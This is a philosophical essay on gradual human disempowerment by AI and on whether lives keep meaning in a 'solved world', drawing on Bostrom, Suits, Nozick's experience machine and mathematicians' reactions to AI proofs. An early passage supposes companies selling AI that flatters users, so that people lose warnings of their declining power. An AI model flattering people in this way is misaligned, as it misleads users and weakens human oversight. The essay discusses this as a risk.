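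Another participant in the discussion thought the royal example counted against Kulveit's argument. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what had happened to those two. On this reading, people who hold power notice when they are losing it and fight back, which is also Jedlička's point, although the kings who fought back still lost.

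To make wide ownership last, the critic proposes that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them by law to keep it invested, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income without needing a new vote each year. A constitution could further protect this arrangement by making it hard to repeal. That would help against an ordinary government with a small majority, but much less against one that controlled the courts and an army of robots, so the guarantee needs some independent force behind it.

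That force might be AI. If everyone had a truthful AI that represented their interests, it could read legislation, spot loopholes and organise opposition. The critic thinks this would fix many oversight problems, and that leaders with honest AI advisers would see their loss of power coming and agree to prevent it. Kulveit asks whom the government's AI would be loyal to. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may come to rubber-stamp its decisions, and if it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship.

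While trying to make the best case for the other side, the critic also raises a commercial problem. Companies might sell AI that flatters its users because people prefer it, and then nobody would get the warning. The critic found this more convincing than expected, but still guesses that a world where alignment succeeds and all humans lose power anyway is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

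Even if that guess is right, it is little comfort to most people. The critic argues that some humans would stay in charge, but anyone outside that small group could be as powerless as if an AI had taken over. Widely held capital and personal AI representatives would help such a person more than a general assurance that humans will own things. Both would be much easier to set up while most people still had some bargaining power.

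### If the provision never fails

Teslo, who has a background in biology and considers curing disease a noble mission, thinks the bargain could be a bad one even if the payments always arrive and the hospitals are superb. She argues that a job gives people status, belonging and some control over their lives as well as money, so AI leaders who answer fears of job loss by promising to cure cancer have misunderstood those fears. She does not think the vague promise of curing disease is worth "a form of permanent deprecation of most humans' existence".

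As evidence, she cites a poll in which Americans strongly preferred a response to AI that creates well-paid jobs over one that provides government income support. But people may want jobs because they doubt the support would last, in which case a guarantee they trusted would change their answer. Someone dying of cancer might also think the bargain is excellent.

People can lose their jobs without losing political power. A retired person has no job, but she can vote, sue the pension fund and move her savings. By contrast, someone might live on a lavish estate whose owner grants her every request but could stop at any time. Philosophers in the republican tradition would call this resident unfree even if the owner never refused her anything, because she lives at the owner's mercy. She has reason to keep the owner happy and avoid requests the owner might dislike. She also cannot correct the owner's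 mistakes about what is good for her or help decide what the estate is for.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also makes the strongest case on the other side, which is that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. The critic compares human control to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Most people have very little influence over their government today, so they might give up almost nothing and get far better decisions. If bad government kills people, keeping it for the sake of dignity is a lot to ask of those who would die.

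This is a good argument for letting AI make most decisions, but a weaker one for giving up the power to take those decisions back. A patient who lets a surgeon operate can choose another surgeon next time, and children grow up and take charge of their own lives. A population that could still dismiss its AI administrators and enforce the dismissal would have lost much less than the resident of the estate. Without that power, it would be betting that the AI was aligned and would stay aligned, with no way to correct a mistake.

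## What is lost when human effort is no longer needed

Suppose people keep the power to dismiss their AI administrators but never have a reason to use it, because the machines do everything well. Nobody is poor or at anyone else's mercy. Some philosophers think these people would still have lost something important, because what they did would hardly matter. On the website for *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom illustrates the problem by asking what a greyhound would do if it caught the mechanical lure it chases, and whether the dog has thought about this.

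As a formal argument, the worry goes like this:

1. A life is meaningful only if the person's effort makes a valuable difference to the world.
2. In a post-instrumental world no human effort makes a valuable difference, because machines can do everything useful at least as well without it.
3. Therefore nobody in a post-instrumental world has a meaningful life.

Anyone who accepts 1 and 2 must accept 3, but 3 is only about meaning. People in such a world might still be happy and glad to be alive, and getting rid of childhood leukaemia might be worth some loss of meaning. A weaker version of the argument treats useful effort as one of several sources of meaning, so people would lose that one and might or might not make up for it elsewhere.

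### From jobs to bedtime stories

In what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, people no longer need to do paid work but still have plenty to do that makes a difference. A father without a job can get fit, learn Italian, find his daughter a winter coat and read to her at bedtime. In deep redundancy, human effort is no longer needed for these activities either. According to the review in Arena Magazine, Bostrom goes through such pastimes one by one and finds that much of what people call intrinsically valuable is valuable in large part for what it achieves.

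Exercise is the easiest case, since nanobots could keep the father fit while he slept. Learning might also stop requiring effort. Hammerton reports that Bostrom devotes a five-page handout to whether AI could edit knowledge and skills directly into the brain. If it could, the father might still take Italian lessons, but he would be drilling irregular verbs that he could have acquired overnight without studying.

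Even shopping, which many people do for fun, could lose some of its appeal, because part of the fun is finding the right thing. Suppose an AI knew a girl's size and taste better than her father does. If he insisted on going to the shops himself, she would end up with a worse coat than the AI would have found.

Parenting is the hardest case. Bostrom imagines an AI nanny that is endlessly patient and responsive and, in the words of the Arena Magazine review, "flawed in all the right ways". If a father sometimes snaps at his daughter and the nanny never would, it may be selfish of him to get in the way. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), is not sure Bostrom is right. Much of caring for someone is small-scale, and he thinks the value of helping each other might well outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better.

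The daughter may also want her father in particular to read to her, and no machine can supply that, however well it reads. Similarly, only the person who broke a promise can apologise for breaking it. In a plastic world somebody could redesign the girl so that she didn't mind who read to her, but it is hard to see why a loving father would want that. Some help is valuable partly because of who gives it, so premise 2 is too strong. These exceptions would still be little comfort to someone who wanted to cure diseases.

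### What sort of effort gives a life meaning

Philosophers disagree about premise 1, that meaning requires making a valuable difference. Thaddeus Metz argued in *Meaning in Life* (2013) that a life gains meaning when a person directs their reason towards the fundamental conditions of human existence, roughly the good, the true and the beautiful. He has in mind people like Nelson Mandela, Einstein and Dostoevsky. According to Hammerton, Bostrom concedes that life in a deep utopia would fall short of Metz's standard, which requires that a person's orientation towards the good actually produce value. Mandela's work, for example, would not have been needed in a country that was already just.

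Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives more hope to people in a solved world. She defines an achievement as a difficult process through which someone competently brings about a result. A process is difficult if it takes a lot of intense effort from the person doing it. The result does not have to be valuable in itself, so a climber who reaches a summit has achieved something even if nobody needed her to be up there. Much of the value lies in using the will and reason to the full. An AI that is better at climbing does not in itself threaten this value, because the climb still takes her as much effort. A pill that made the climb easy would be more of a problem, and she would have to choose not to take it to keep the climb difficult.

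If Bradford is right, people could still achieve things when nobody needed the results, and a defender of the purpose argument would have to explain why such achievements couldn't make a life meaningful. The defender could answer that they are not important enough, since we admire someone who climbs a mountain to bring medicine to a village more than someone who climbs it for exercise, though both make the same effort. But this shows only that useful achievements are better, which is the modest version of the argument.

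John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that achievement is already disappearing from some workplaces. They called this an "achievement gap", the counterpart of the "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine does harm and nobody is clearly to blame. According to Lucas Scripter's summary in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026), the achievement gap appears when people no longer play a crucial role in producing valuable outcomes. A radiologist who used to find tumours herself might now sign off on what an AI has found. Her patients are better off and her pay may be the same, but she can take less credit for the diagnosis.

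Scripter reports that the philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther extend the idea by adding a "striving gap", because automation can take away the process of trying as well as the result. The radiologist has also lost the hour of looking hard at a difficult scan. Bradford would presumably care more about that hour, since that was when the radiologist made the effort.

### Whether being replaceable removes the credit

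"Making a difference" can mean bringing about something good, or bringing about something good that would not have happened otherwise.

Almost everyone already fails the stricter test. If a nurse had never applied for her job, the hospital would have hired someone else and the patients would have got their injections. Alfred Russel Wallace thought of natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, so biology would probably have had the theory soon enough without Darwin. Yet nobody concludes that the nurse's work or Darwin's was meaningless. People in a solved world can also pass the looser test. A man who bakes a loaf for his neighbour has fed her, even if a machine would otherwise have done so. The purpose argument therefore seems to switch between the two tests, because premise 1 is only plausible with the looser one, while the claim that effort in a solved world makes no difference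 requires the stricter one.

This is a serious problem for the argument, but its defenders have a good reply. The nurse is less replaceable than she looks, because her replacement would have to leave another job that somebody needed done. If all nurses stopped work tomorrow, patients would die, whereas in a post-instrumental world everybody could stop at once and nothing would go wrong. Doing a share of the work that people need may be enough for meaning today, but in a solved world there would be no such work.

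Discovery raises a similar question. Lederman grew up believing that discovering something was one of the best things a person could do, and he compares today's researchers to the last polar explorers. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, a month after Roald Amundsen, and was devastated to arrive "without the reward of priority". If machines discover everything first, researchers will all be in Scott's position. Lederman used to think this would be an irreparable loss but has changed his mind. He imagines finding out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, and thinks Fleming's life would be no worse for it, because Fleming still saved thousands or perhaps millions of people.

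The example shows that coming first is not what matters most. But if the alien had also left an unlimited supply of penicillin in every hospital, Fleming's work would have saved nobody, and it would be much harder to deny that he had lost something. A solved world would be more like this second case, because machines would have both made the discovery and cured the patients.

However, credit does not depend only on results. A lifeguard who swims out to a drowning child deserves thanks even if a rescue robot would have got there at the same moment. But if she knew that the robot was faster and switched it off so that she could help instead, she would deserve blame. Once machines are better at rescuing than she is, she can still swim, but she can no longer do the rescuing without putting the child at greater risk.

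### Loving the good without producing it

Bostrom's main reply is that people can be oriented towards the good without producing any of it. Hammerton explains that Bostrom thinks someone could do this just by being a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around them. A deep utopia would offer more chances to do this than the present world, since it would contain more good things and leave more time to notice them. Bostrom asks why that shouldn't be enough for a meaningful life.

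He builds this into a theory he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". A purpose is encompassing if it shapes much of a person's life, and transcendental if the reasons for adopting it come from beyond the person's everyday concerns. A monk's devotion to God is one example. The monk may produce very little, but he organises his life around something he considers far more important than himself, and many people would call that life meaningful.

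Love of the good need not be hollow just because a person never has occasion to act on it. Someone can be a devoted friend all his life without ever being asked for a kidney, and we do not think less of the friendship. We would think less of a man who claimed to love justice but ignored every injustice he came across, because he had opportunities to act and didn't take them. People in a solved world could be ready to help in the same way as the friend, though neither they nor anyone else would find out whether they really would have helped.

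Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its competitors. Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory would allow very meaningful lives in a deep utopia, but he gives readers who agree with Metz that a meaningful life requires producing value little reason to change their minds. The purpose argument has the same weakness, since it assumes without argument that appreciating value isn't enough for a meaningful life.

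Bostrom also argues that even if lives in a deep utopia lacked some meaning, they could contain enough pleasure and beauty to make up for it. Hammerton replies that this requires an account of how to weigh meaning against the other things that make a life good, which Bostrom does not provide. It is difficult to see how anyone could determine the exact weights, but a rough answer may be possible in many cases. Most people would presumably accept some loss of meaning to avoid watching a child die, and few would want to give up all meaning for pleasure.

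### Grief for work

Lederman's essay starts from the "fits of dread" he began to have, about once a week, after the release of ChatGPT, at the thought that everyone might lose their job. He wanted to know whether the dread was evidence that a world without necessary work would be worse, or only that he would miss the world he knew.

In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the modern word "robot", the factory manager promises that robots will end poverty and free people from labour. The engineer Alquist answers that there was "something good in service". Lederman agrees that meeting other people's needs makes one's own life go better, and that being unable to do so would be a real loss. Karl Marx went further in his 1844 notebooks, where he argued that people become fully human by producing things for one another. Agatonović (2025) objects that Bostrom overlooks how meaning and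 values are intrinsically tied to work.

That objection is hard to accept if "work" means a paid job, because it would leave out parents at home and volunteers. If "work" means any useful effort, the objection is close to premise 1 and needs the same defence.

Lederman doubts that the loss would outweigh the gains. He points out that many people dislike their jobs, and gives the example of Luo Huazhang, a factory worker in Sichuan who quit and whose 2021 post "Lying Flat is Justice" went viral. He also finds something narcissistic in regretting the end of other people's suffering "just because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero". This is a strong objection to preserving disease so that doctors have something to do. The evidence about bad jobs supports him less, because it concerns only paid work, and people who hate working in a factory may still want to be useful to their children.

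Lederman explains his dread by describing Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. Its dialects have words for every stage in preparing chestnuts, which people there once depended on for food. Every hundred yards of the path up to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to use the names, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. It is reasonable to grieve for what the valley has lost, but the old people don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Lederman thinks his grief for necessary work is similar, in that a person can feel it and still be glad, on balance, that such work has gone.

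This explains how sensible people could dread a world better than ours, but it does not prove that the world would be better. Lederman believes that love, friendship and new works of art would more than make up for the loss of work, but this relies on a judgement about their relative value, much as Bostrom's view does. One commenter on the essay thought that most people could not find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games. Another, who had been retired for over four years, said he was happy with films, video games and books and did not look for meaning at all.

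Even with these consolations, Lederman fears that people might no longer feel part of the greatest intellectual projects. He is not a leading thinker, but he understands enough of what leading thinkers are doing to feel that he belongs to the same team. Computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter worries that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. If so, people might enjoy the results of its work without understanding it, whereas a less gifted mathematician can at least follow some of Einstein's. Cognitive enhancement might help people keep up, but someone changed enough to follow a superintelligence might have little in common with the person who feared being left behind.

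### People caught in the transition

Lederman expects his grandchildren to know how to live in the new world but is less sure that he will. Scripter's paper in *AI & Society* is about people in Lederman's position. Scripter considers a period when AI has taken many people's jobs but much of the population is still employed, and leaves aside the far future in which nobody has ever worked.

People often respond to fears about job loss by saying that meaning can be found elsewhere, such as in families, hobbies and voluntary work. Danaher thinks these sources are often better, because most paid work has serious drawbacks. The economist Daniel Susskind suggests that people find meaning in their jobs mainly because they spend so much of their lives at work, and that they might find it in something else if they spent their days on that instead. Scripter grants that the connection between work and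 meaning depends on the society and the person, but he points out that the first people to lose their jobs will live in a society that still judges them by whether they have one.

Scripter favours theories on which meaning comes from commitments and identities that a person builds up over many years. Suppose that self-driving lorries replaced truckers almost overnight. A man who had driven for thirty years would lose his income, his routine and much of his sense of who he was. Somebody else might find great meaning in learning the cello, but the trucker cannot simply decide to care about it. Scripter calls this the "accessibility problem", and a universal basic income could replace the man's wages without solving it.

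Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life a "meaning whack", and the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a role or skill, a "meaning wipe". The trucker would suffer both. He would have had no time to prepare for the sudden change, and he could not move to another company because it affected all trucking.

Scripter accepts that some people would adapt easily and others with time and effort, but he argues that we cannot assume everyone would. This limited claim is convincing, although studies of unemployment are needed to estimate how many people would be badly affected. It gives little support to the purpose argument, however, because if meaning comes from identities that people form over a lifetime, a child who grew up in a post-instrumental world could form one that did not depend on being needed.

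Scripter is sympathetic to slowing the development and adoption of AI, which could let many truckers reach retirement before trucks drive themselves. But if this also delayed new medicines, some people would die waiting for them, so it would be better to slow particular uses of AI where that is possible.

*Obsolescence without hostility* (Mishra, 2026), a more pessimistic paper in the same journal, gives reasons to worry about the later generations too. Mishra argues that meaning has historically depended on necessity. Scarcity forced people to take part in shared efforts, which gave them roles, and those roles brought recognition and purpose. If AI makes human involvement unnecessary, people lose the need that started this process. Mishra doubts that they could replace it by choosing their own purposes, because he thinks meaning also depends on real differences between people and on outcomes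 that are not settled in advance. Advanced optimisation would reduce those differences by making everyone converge on whatever works best. He calls the result "extinction by success" because humans would become irrelevant without any machine being hostile to them.

People's roles might come from something other than necessity, even if necessity has produced most of them so far. A grandmother, for example, can have a place in her family even if no one would go hungry without her. People could also remain important to how society turns out if they kept the power to overrule their AI administrators. They would then have at least one important job, deciding what the machines should do. Ankit Mishra's argument is strongest if people give up that power, as they might if the machines were much better at governing.

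### What mathematicians wanted from mathematics

Mathematicians have already had to ask what their effort is for. In a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, later published as the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) assumed that machines would be able to do research-level mathematics and asked what the goals of mathematical research were. The question soon became practical. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down.

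Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they say solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Until recently, solving a famous problem was a sure sign that someone had new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also set problems to develop their students' skills. The signatories fear that if AI companies produce answers faster than people can absorb them, mathematics may lose the new ideas and skilled people that were supposed to come from working on problems.

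Tao later described the change as a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". In the slides for a talk, *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he explains that solving problems was a fairly accurate proxy for the field's deeper goals when proofs were rare and hard to find, but no longer is now that AI can produce many of them quickly.

Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives a good example of what someone can gain from a problem without solving it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says, among other things, that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on:

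| Step | Numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences again | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

Gowers noticed that repeatedly taking differences between successive cubes always led to a constant, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and that higher powers followed a similar pattern. This got him nowhere near a proof, and Euler had dealt with the cubes more than 200 years earlier. His effort added nothing to mathematics, but when he later studied difference sequences properly, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

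Gowers nevertheless refused to sign. He thinks mathematicians range from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, also did not sign. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it. Telling him that answers were only a proxy would not help much, because AI threatens to take away the part he cares about.

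Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody now regrets the convenience of GPS. But sailors wanted longitude to know where they were, and they can learn that from GPS. Mathematicians who want to understand why a theorem is true can't learn why from a machine's assurance that it is true. Nguyen replies in part that they already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that having more answers might make them think harder about which ones are worth understanding.

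The mathematician William Thurston was already arguing in 1994 that his field's purpose was to advance human understanding, so the signatories did not invent this answer once machines could do the work that used to win prizes. In the other response, Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but finds it strange to blame machines for producing results when universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the same thing. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly argues that theorems were always the "residue" of mathematical work and that the economics of the field was based on mistaking them for its product.

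In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a computer can check step by step, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and use elsewhere. OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof and a written manuscript for its Navier–Stokes result, but De Toffoli and Duede think it is unclear whether mathematicians have gained the understanding they wanted. They therefore reject the advice that mathematicians should "keep playing", as chess players did after computers beat them. That advice treats mathematics as a game, when mathematicians still have concepts to invent, questions to ask and students to teach.

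This is a good defence of mathematicians in 2026, but it depends on AI being worse at those other things. Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while remaining limited in other ways. A superintelligence could presumably choose better questions than people do and explain the answers more clearly. A student would still have to understand the mathematics herself, and for a while that would give her a reason to work through the problems. But if brain editing ever became as good as Bostrom imagines, she could understand Navier–Stokes without working through any problems, and she would need some other reason to do them.

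## What could still fill a life

In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the "squishy bits" together. People have always had to pay the rent, brush their teeth and find food, and these chores give their days structure. Bostrom asks whether people without such chores would become contented "pleasure blobs", or whether something else could structure their lives.

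The Independent reports that his answer is a set of five "rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, richness of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose, and ties to other people and their traditions. A person could have all five at once. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats them as answers to people with increasingly strict ideas about what counts as cheating. For example, someone who thinks artificial bliss is cheating can read Shakespeare, and someone who finds reading too passive can climb Everest.

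### Pleasure and the experience machine

Bostrom admits that raw pleasure is an uninteresting topic, but he thinks it might be the most important item on the list. Alexander imagines walking in the woods at sunrise while feeling the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement Einstein felt on first glimpsing relativity. Most people instead picture an addict on a dirty mattress, and Bostrom suspects that many would change their minds if they experienced the pleasure themselves. This argument is weak by itself, because people who try heroin sometimes change their minds about heroin too.

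For a hedonist, the first defence is enough. Hedonism here is the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself, and everything else is good for us only if it leads to pleasure. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others.

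Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine. If they are right to refuse, something besides pleasure must matter, such as actually writing a novel rather than only seeming to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this is not a strict proof, since most people could value reality and be wrong. The argument is better understood as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people refuse because contact with reality is good for them. It fails if something else explains the refusals better.

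In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation by reversing the story. In the version retold by The Chronicle of Higher Education, a man turns up one Saturday morning, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard told each group of 24 students something different about the life waiting outside. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% chose to stay in the machine if the alternative was a maximum security prison. Half chose to stay even when they would have woken up as a millionaire in Monaco, where they could have had both reality and plenty of pleasure.

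De Brigard concluded that people tend to prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. This preference, which psychologists call status quo bias, would explain why people refuse to enter the experience machine but also refuse to leave if they are already in it.

His design made the machine the status quo, so the bias now favoured the machine. Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He asked people to advise a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences were in the machine. Boris must choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and will then forget having chosen. A small majority advised him to choose the machine, though only 16% of a similar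 group would have entered Nozick's original one themselves.

Rowland objected that Boris's two lives differ in pleasure as well as in reality, so someone could think that reality matters and still advise Boris to give it up for a much happier life. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

| Survey | Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
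| Weijers | Enter Nozick's original machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Advise Boris, who would be happier in the machine | 82 | 55% |
| Rowland | Advise Boris, who would be equally happy in either | 81 | 10% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rowland's survey badly flawed because people could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would think. But Rowland also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A problem that is harder to answer is that the two lives are equally happy, so people give up no happiness by choosing the real one, and anyone who suspects that reality matters a little has a reason to choose it. The result suggests that most people give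 reality some weight, but the weight might be tiny.

Later surveys by Dan Weijers suggest that some of the attachment to reality is attachment to particular people. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a more enjoyable machine, and 42% said yes. When he told another 101 that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, where nobody could reach them, 68% said yes. De Brigard's students may also have been thinking of relationships, since waking up in Monaco would have meant leaving everyone they knew.

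These surveys are small, and respondents don't always accept the scenario as described. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's earlier survey ignored one of its conditions, for example by worrying that it might break down. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, denies that majorities in favour of a modified machine show that most people are open to hedonism. Still, the surveys make it hard to treat a gut refusal as proof that reality matters. They also give readers a reason to distrust their first reaction to a solved world, because such a world would be a huge departure from the status quo. Likewise, if people living in a solved world refused to leave, that would not prove that it was good.

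A solved world also need not resemble Nozick's tank, since the walk at sunrise could take place in a real wood with a real friend. In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of people favoured the machine, but 53% favoured a pill that gave them similar pleasure without changing what they saw and heard. The blog Hands and Cities notes that stories about experience machines often leave out whether anybody else inside is conscious. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) gives the example of Second Life, an online world where users already find meaning. Unlike the person in Nozick's tank, they know where they are and meet other people there.

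Even so, a person could feel ecstatic about nothing. People who object to that want to take pleasure in things that deserve it.

### Something to admire and something to do

Bostrom's second defence, "experience texture", gives pleasure an object. People could take pleasure in contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness. He points out that some religious traditions describe heaven similarly, as contemplating God's perfect goodness and feeling love and happiness as a result.

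In a plastic world, people could also improve their ability to appreciate things. Alexander suggests that technology could give an ordinary reader the judgement of the literary critic Harold Bloom, and then the ability to enjoy art as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. Similarly, someone baffled by quantum physics could come to see why it is beautiful, even if machines had made all the discoveries. Many scholars already spend their lives studying books they did not write, and few people would call their lives meaningless. A separate worry is that people might eventually run out of things to appreciate.

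This would satisfy someone who loved music but didn't want to play it. A pianist would still want to play, and the third defence allows for activities that people value in themselves, such as singing, dancing and walking a dog. Having a machine do these defeats the purpose, because an owner whose robot walks the dog misses the walk.

Alexander describes a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the morning paper, drinks tea, walks his dog, plays snooker and spends the evening by the fire with Jane Austen. He is probably quite happy, and hardly anyone would accuse him of cheating. In the past, a life like this depended on servants and tenants who had much less leisure. If machines did their work, everyone could live as he does. People worrying about meaning can easily overlook this attraction of a solved world.

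But nothing in the aristocrat's day is very difficult, except perhaps the snooker. He can't fail at a walk, and it doesn't matter if he turns back early. Some people would be happy with this for decades, but others would soon start timing their walks to beat yesterday's time, which makes the walk more like a game.

### Suits's utopia of games

People in a solved world could adopt goals that rule out technological shortcuts, such as asking an AI to do the task. Bostrom calls this artificial purpose, and people could have as much of it as they liked. Golf already works this way. As he told Clearer Thinking, the goal of getting a ball into 18 holes includes a restriction on how to reach it, so carrying the ball there doesn't count.

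The philosopher Bernard Suits had worked out the logic of this in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Its hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable, who refuses to work even to save his own life and spends his last days defending play to his disciples. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In full, his definition requires:

- a goal that one could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole or a runner being past a line;
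- rules that forbid the most efficient means of reaching it, such as carrying the ball or cutting across the middle of the track;
- acceptance of those rules because they make the activity possible.

The last condition excludes a lot of ordinary life. A postman who walks because the law bans vans from the park has a goal and a rule against the more efficient means, but he obeys the rule because it is the law, so he isn't playing a game. He would be playing one if he raced a colleague round the park on his day off.

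Suits then imagined a utopia in which machines supply any good as soon as somebody thinks of it, every scientific question has an answer on file, and nobody has psychological troubles. Work would have no purpose there, and there would be no good deeds because nobody would need help. Suits thought art would disappear too, since it depends on people's hopes and frustrations. He introduced two inhabitants who want something to do. John Striver wants to build a house by hand, although he could have one immediately, and William Seeker wants to solve a scientific problem without looking up the answer. By Suits's definition, both are playing games, because each rejects the efficient means of reaching his goal for the sake of the activity.

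Suits concluded that people in utopia would only play games, and that playing games is therefore the ideal of existence. His argument is convincing for activities that take effort, since anyone who works hard at what a machine would do instantly has chosen an unnecessary obstacle, but it is less convincing for others. Looking at the sea or talking to a friend is not an inefficient way of achieving some other goal. Walking a dog isn't a game either, unless you time it. So a solved world could contain more than games.

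At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people like Striver and Seeker decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that long-solved problems need solving again. They convince others, then ban the computers. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival and forgets that they began as games. The Grasshopper fears that most people could not bear to learn that they were only playing.

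The courtier Saint-Simon, who had no need to work, seems to have found an artificial purpose at the court of Louis XIV. Brennan (2026), in *Blahtopias*, quotes an article about him by Clara Collier. He lived among plays, operas and masques, but spent much of his life in legal disputes over which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear ceremonial headgear in front of dukes. These were arbitrary rules in a contest for rank, but he took them very seriously. The contest made him petty and constantly offended, so a utopia of games would need better games than this.

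John Danaher argued that AI is creating an achievement gap at work, but he is more optimistic about games. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he compares two responses to automation. In his "cyborg utopia", people merge with technology to keep up with machines and stay useful. In his "virtual utopia", they leave the useful work to machines and devote themselves to games and other pursuits that they know have low stakes. Danaher prefers the second, partly because becoming cyborgs might prolong the competition that makes working life unpleasant.

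Danaher argues that games can supply much of what people admire in work. Players develop skills, learn to lose gracefully, make friends and master something difficult, even if the result isn't useful. "Virtual" here doesn't have to mean wearing a headset. Unlike the people in Nozick's experience machine, players would know what they were doing, make their own choices and play with real people. Danaher also borrows Nozick's idea that utopia should be a framework in which people can form many different communities. Chess players and mountaineers could each have their own without having to agree on the best game.

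This is a good defence of games as part of a life. It is less clear whether they could fill most of a life, because people have nearly always played them alongside things that needed doing. Danaher's utopia also offers little to a person who wants the outcome to matter. A doctor who went into medicine to cure people would not be consoled by a medical simulator, however much skill it required.

### If sport holds no surprises

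Alexander doubts that even games could fill a life. In Astral Codex Ten, he argues that weightlifting is exciting now partly because nobody fully understands talent or training, so a lifter might have an unsuspected gift or discover a better way to train. If a computer could use anyone's genes to predict exactly how much they would lift after one or two years on a perfect training programme, only the few people with the best genes would be worth watching. The winner among them would be whoever followed the programme most closely, and a lifter might lose the gold medal because he missed a session to attend his mother's funeral.

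Team sports would be harder to forecast, since even a superb model might not predict every gust of wind. Alexander imagines the model giving the Red Sox a 78.6% chance of winning, which seems fairly harmless because bookmakers already publish odds and people still watch. Card games with a well-shuffled pack would also keep their suspense. Weightlifting could ban forecasts, just as golf bans carrying the ball, though it might be hard to stop spectators from looking at them. Even with a forecast, the weights would be just as hard to lift, so on Bradford's account lifting them would still be an achievement.

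Chess is the nearest thing we have to a test. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have since become far stronger than any person. Burke (2026), in *What if Everything Goes Right?*, observes that many people still play chess, but that professional play now largely consists of imitating machines as skilfully as possible. The survival of chess is encouraging, but its best players now spend much of their time learning what computers have found, which is close to what Alexander fears for weightlifting.

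He also worries that if athletes could buy robot bodies, the richest would win. Even if everyone kept a biological body, parents could select or edit their children's genes, and rivals would keep arguing about which changes were fair. Some sailing competitions avoid a similar problem by giving every crew the same design of boat, and organisers could standardise bodies in the same way. But they would need to inspect people very closely, and if they also made everyone's brain the same, only luck might separate the competitors. These problems arise from competition, so they wouldn't affect someone who climbed alone and didn't care how fast anyone else was.

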